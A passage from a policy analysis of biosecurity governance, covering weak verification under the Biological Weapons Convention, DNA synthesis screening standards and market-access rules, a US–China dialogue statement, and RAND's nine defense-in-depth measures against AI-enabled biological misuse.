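The convention also has no system for checking whether members comply. Its best-known failure came early, when the Soviet Union joined and then ran a very large secret weapons programme. In the 1990s members negotiated a protocol with compulsory declarations and visits to laboratories, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and could expose its drug companies' secrets. Members are now supposed to exchange yearly reports, but many do not submit them. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security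 Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

Most accusations therefore rest on intelligence that outsiders cannot examine. Hopkins notes that in 2021 the US director of national intelligence said publicly for the first time that North Korea, a member of the convention, had developed and produced biological agents for weapons. An inspection system might confirm or refute such a claim.

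Verification is harder for biology than for nuclear weapons because a vaccine factory and a weapons programme can use much of the same equipment. AI makes it harder still because design work can take place on ordinary computers that inspectors would not think to visit. A state would still have to produce and test an agent before it had a weapon, and inspections could detect those steps whether or not AI contributed to the design. In December 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group whose subjects include compliance and verification, but any new system would need the agreement of governments that have disagreed about verification for decades.

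Even a well-verified treaty would be of limited use against a lone attacker. Inspectors could check whether a government was running a weapons programme, but not what every individual in the country was doing. Countries would have to rely on national rules for suppliers and laboratories to guard against individuals.

### Standards, market access and statements

There is no prospect of a treaty on screening soon, so most practical proposals rely on industry and trade. In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 20688-2, which Zakaria and colleagues describe as the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening DNA orders. It covers genes and longer pieces of DNA, while a companion standard on short pieces deals with production and quality. Neither standard obliges any country to act, but governments can adopt the wording of ISO 20688-2, and a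 supplier can seek one certification under it for several markets.

IBBIS has tried to lower the cost of screening by developing free software with experts from four continents. It is based in Switzerland partly so that suppliers do not see the software as a tool of any one government. A Chinese or Indian company, for example, might hesitate to depend on an American screener. Hopkins says that nearly all the companies that sell screening services are American, and treats this as an export opportunity for the United States. Other governments may see it as a reason to be cautious, since a screener learns what its clients' customers are ordering.

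Market-access rules have more force because they threaten a supplier's sales. Hopkins estimates that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and suggests that American requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, since foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to American customers.

That estimate is too high for the current policy because it assumes a rule for the whole American market, whereas NSTM-6 covers only buyers with federal money. Suppose, for illustration, that American buyers make 35% of the world's purchases and that 60% of those involve federal money. The policy would then directly cover 21% of the world's purchases. It would affect more only if suppliers chose to screen their other customers too.

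Its coverage of the most sensitive research is better. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, so the condition should cover most of the rest. But Batalis's objection about lone attackers still applies.

Hopkins also proposes using trade agreements. Governments could notify their screening rules to the World Trade Organization and recognise each other's certificates, so that a supplier certified in the EU would not need a second audit to sell to an American university. This would save careful suppliers money, but each government would rely on the other's audits, which is sensible only if both test suppliers in practice.

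Information is harder to share than standards. A customer whom one supplier refuses may try another, so it would help if suppliers warned each other. Hopkins observes that mistrust between the United States and China discourages this kind of exchange, even though the largest Chinese suppliers follow the same consortium's protocol. Mutual recognition of certificates avoids part of the problem because it does not require suppliers to share customers' names.

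Senior researchers from China and Western countries have tried to build agreement more directly through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Participants met in London from 17 to 19 April 2026 and issued a statement. According to the Shanghai report's summary, the statement recommends that states recognise AI-enabled biological misuse as a common threat and commit to preventing it, including through tiered oversight and international coordination on DNA screening.

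The statement isn't binding, and "tiered oversight" could mean many things. The statement matters because people who advise rival governments agreed on DNA screening as a starting point. Screening suits cooperation better than limits on AI models do, because neither country would have to slow its AI developers. China could act on the recommendation by adopting a national rule that requires the screening BGI and Tsingke already attest to.

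### RAND's nine measures

The most detailed recent plan for joining these safeguards together comes from RAND (2026), in a report of August 2026. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, says that today's safeguards are "fragmented across companies, governments and countries" and not designed to work together. The team considered what different attackers could do at each step before an attack, and how each safeguard would get in their way. The nine measures fall into four groups:

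- Three make dangerous knowledge and AI tools harder to obtain, for example by protecting open-source models against misuse and vetting the users of sensitive systems.
- One expands the screening of products and customers to more of the biological materials an attacker would need.
- Three are meant to deter attacks through early warning, tracing an attack to its source, and a rapid response to outbreaks.
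- Two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments.

The mixture reflects a judgement that different measures work against different attackers. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary of the report, restrictions on information and materials may stop an individual with few resources, but a state or a well-funded group can get around them. Such groups are more likely to be deterred by the prospect of being identified, or by a public health system good enough to make the attack fail. RAND therefore treats preparedness as a deterrent as well as a way to limit damage.

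The claim of fragmentation is well supported. The country table shows different kinds of rule at nearly every point, and Harvard's Belfer Center separately describes American governance as fragmented and slow. Fragmentation can help, because separate safeguards run by separate bodies are harder to defeat all at once. The problem is that nobody sees all the requests a person makes. Someone might question several AI models and approach several suppliers, and each company would see only one ambiguous request.

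RAND proposes shared infrastructure for pooling these signals. It would need rules on who receives the reports, how long they keep them and what happens to innocent scientists whose ordinary work looks odd when the signals are combined. Monrad and colleagues also want better ways to report signs of misuse to the police. They warn that AI agents and new laboratory methods may make screening less reliable than they once hoped, which strengthens the case for detection.

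How much protection several safeguards give together depends on whether they fail independently. If three safeguards each stop half of all attempts and fail independently, only one attempt in eight gets past all three. But if the same people can get past every one of them, half of all attempts succeed and the second and third safeguards add nothing. Zakaria and colleagues make this point about differences between countries, where an attacker who can choose the country with the weakest rule at each step faces the weakest combination available, however good the best rules are.

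RAND also says that several of the nine measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Its announcement does not name them, but the clearest case seems to be safeguards on open-source models, because users can switch to a model from another country. Screening and managed access have the same weakness to a smaller degree, since a foreign supplier or developer may offer a substitute. Sharing warning signs between governments requires at least one other government to take part.

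Tracing attacks and responding to outbreaks depend less on other countries. A country that can quickly identify a new disease and produce a vaccine protects its own people wherever the attack began, although it would lose time if the first cases appeared in a country that could not detect them or chose not to report them. Monitoring the use of AI models falls in between. American companies can watch for misuse by their customers worldwide, but they cannot monitor people who run models on their own computers.

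The plan rests on expert judgement, and RAND has not measured how much the nine measures together would reduce the risk. Guerra told Axios that AI capabilities in biology are advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". RAND wants governments to start now because some of the measures will take years to build. Governments may find it hard to agree on how urgent that is. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, an account of a 2025 workshop in Paris with about 25 experts, says that scientists and policymakers still do not fully understand how capable the leading models are or how much harm they could enable. A government that doubts the danger has little reason to pay for a safeguard that mostly benefits other countries.
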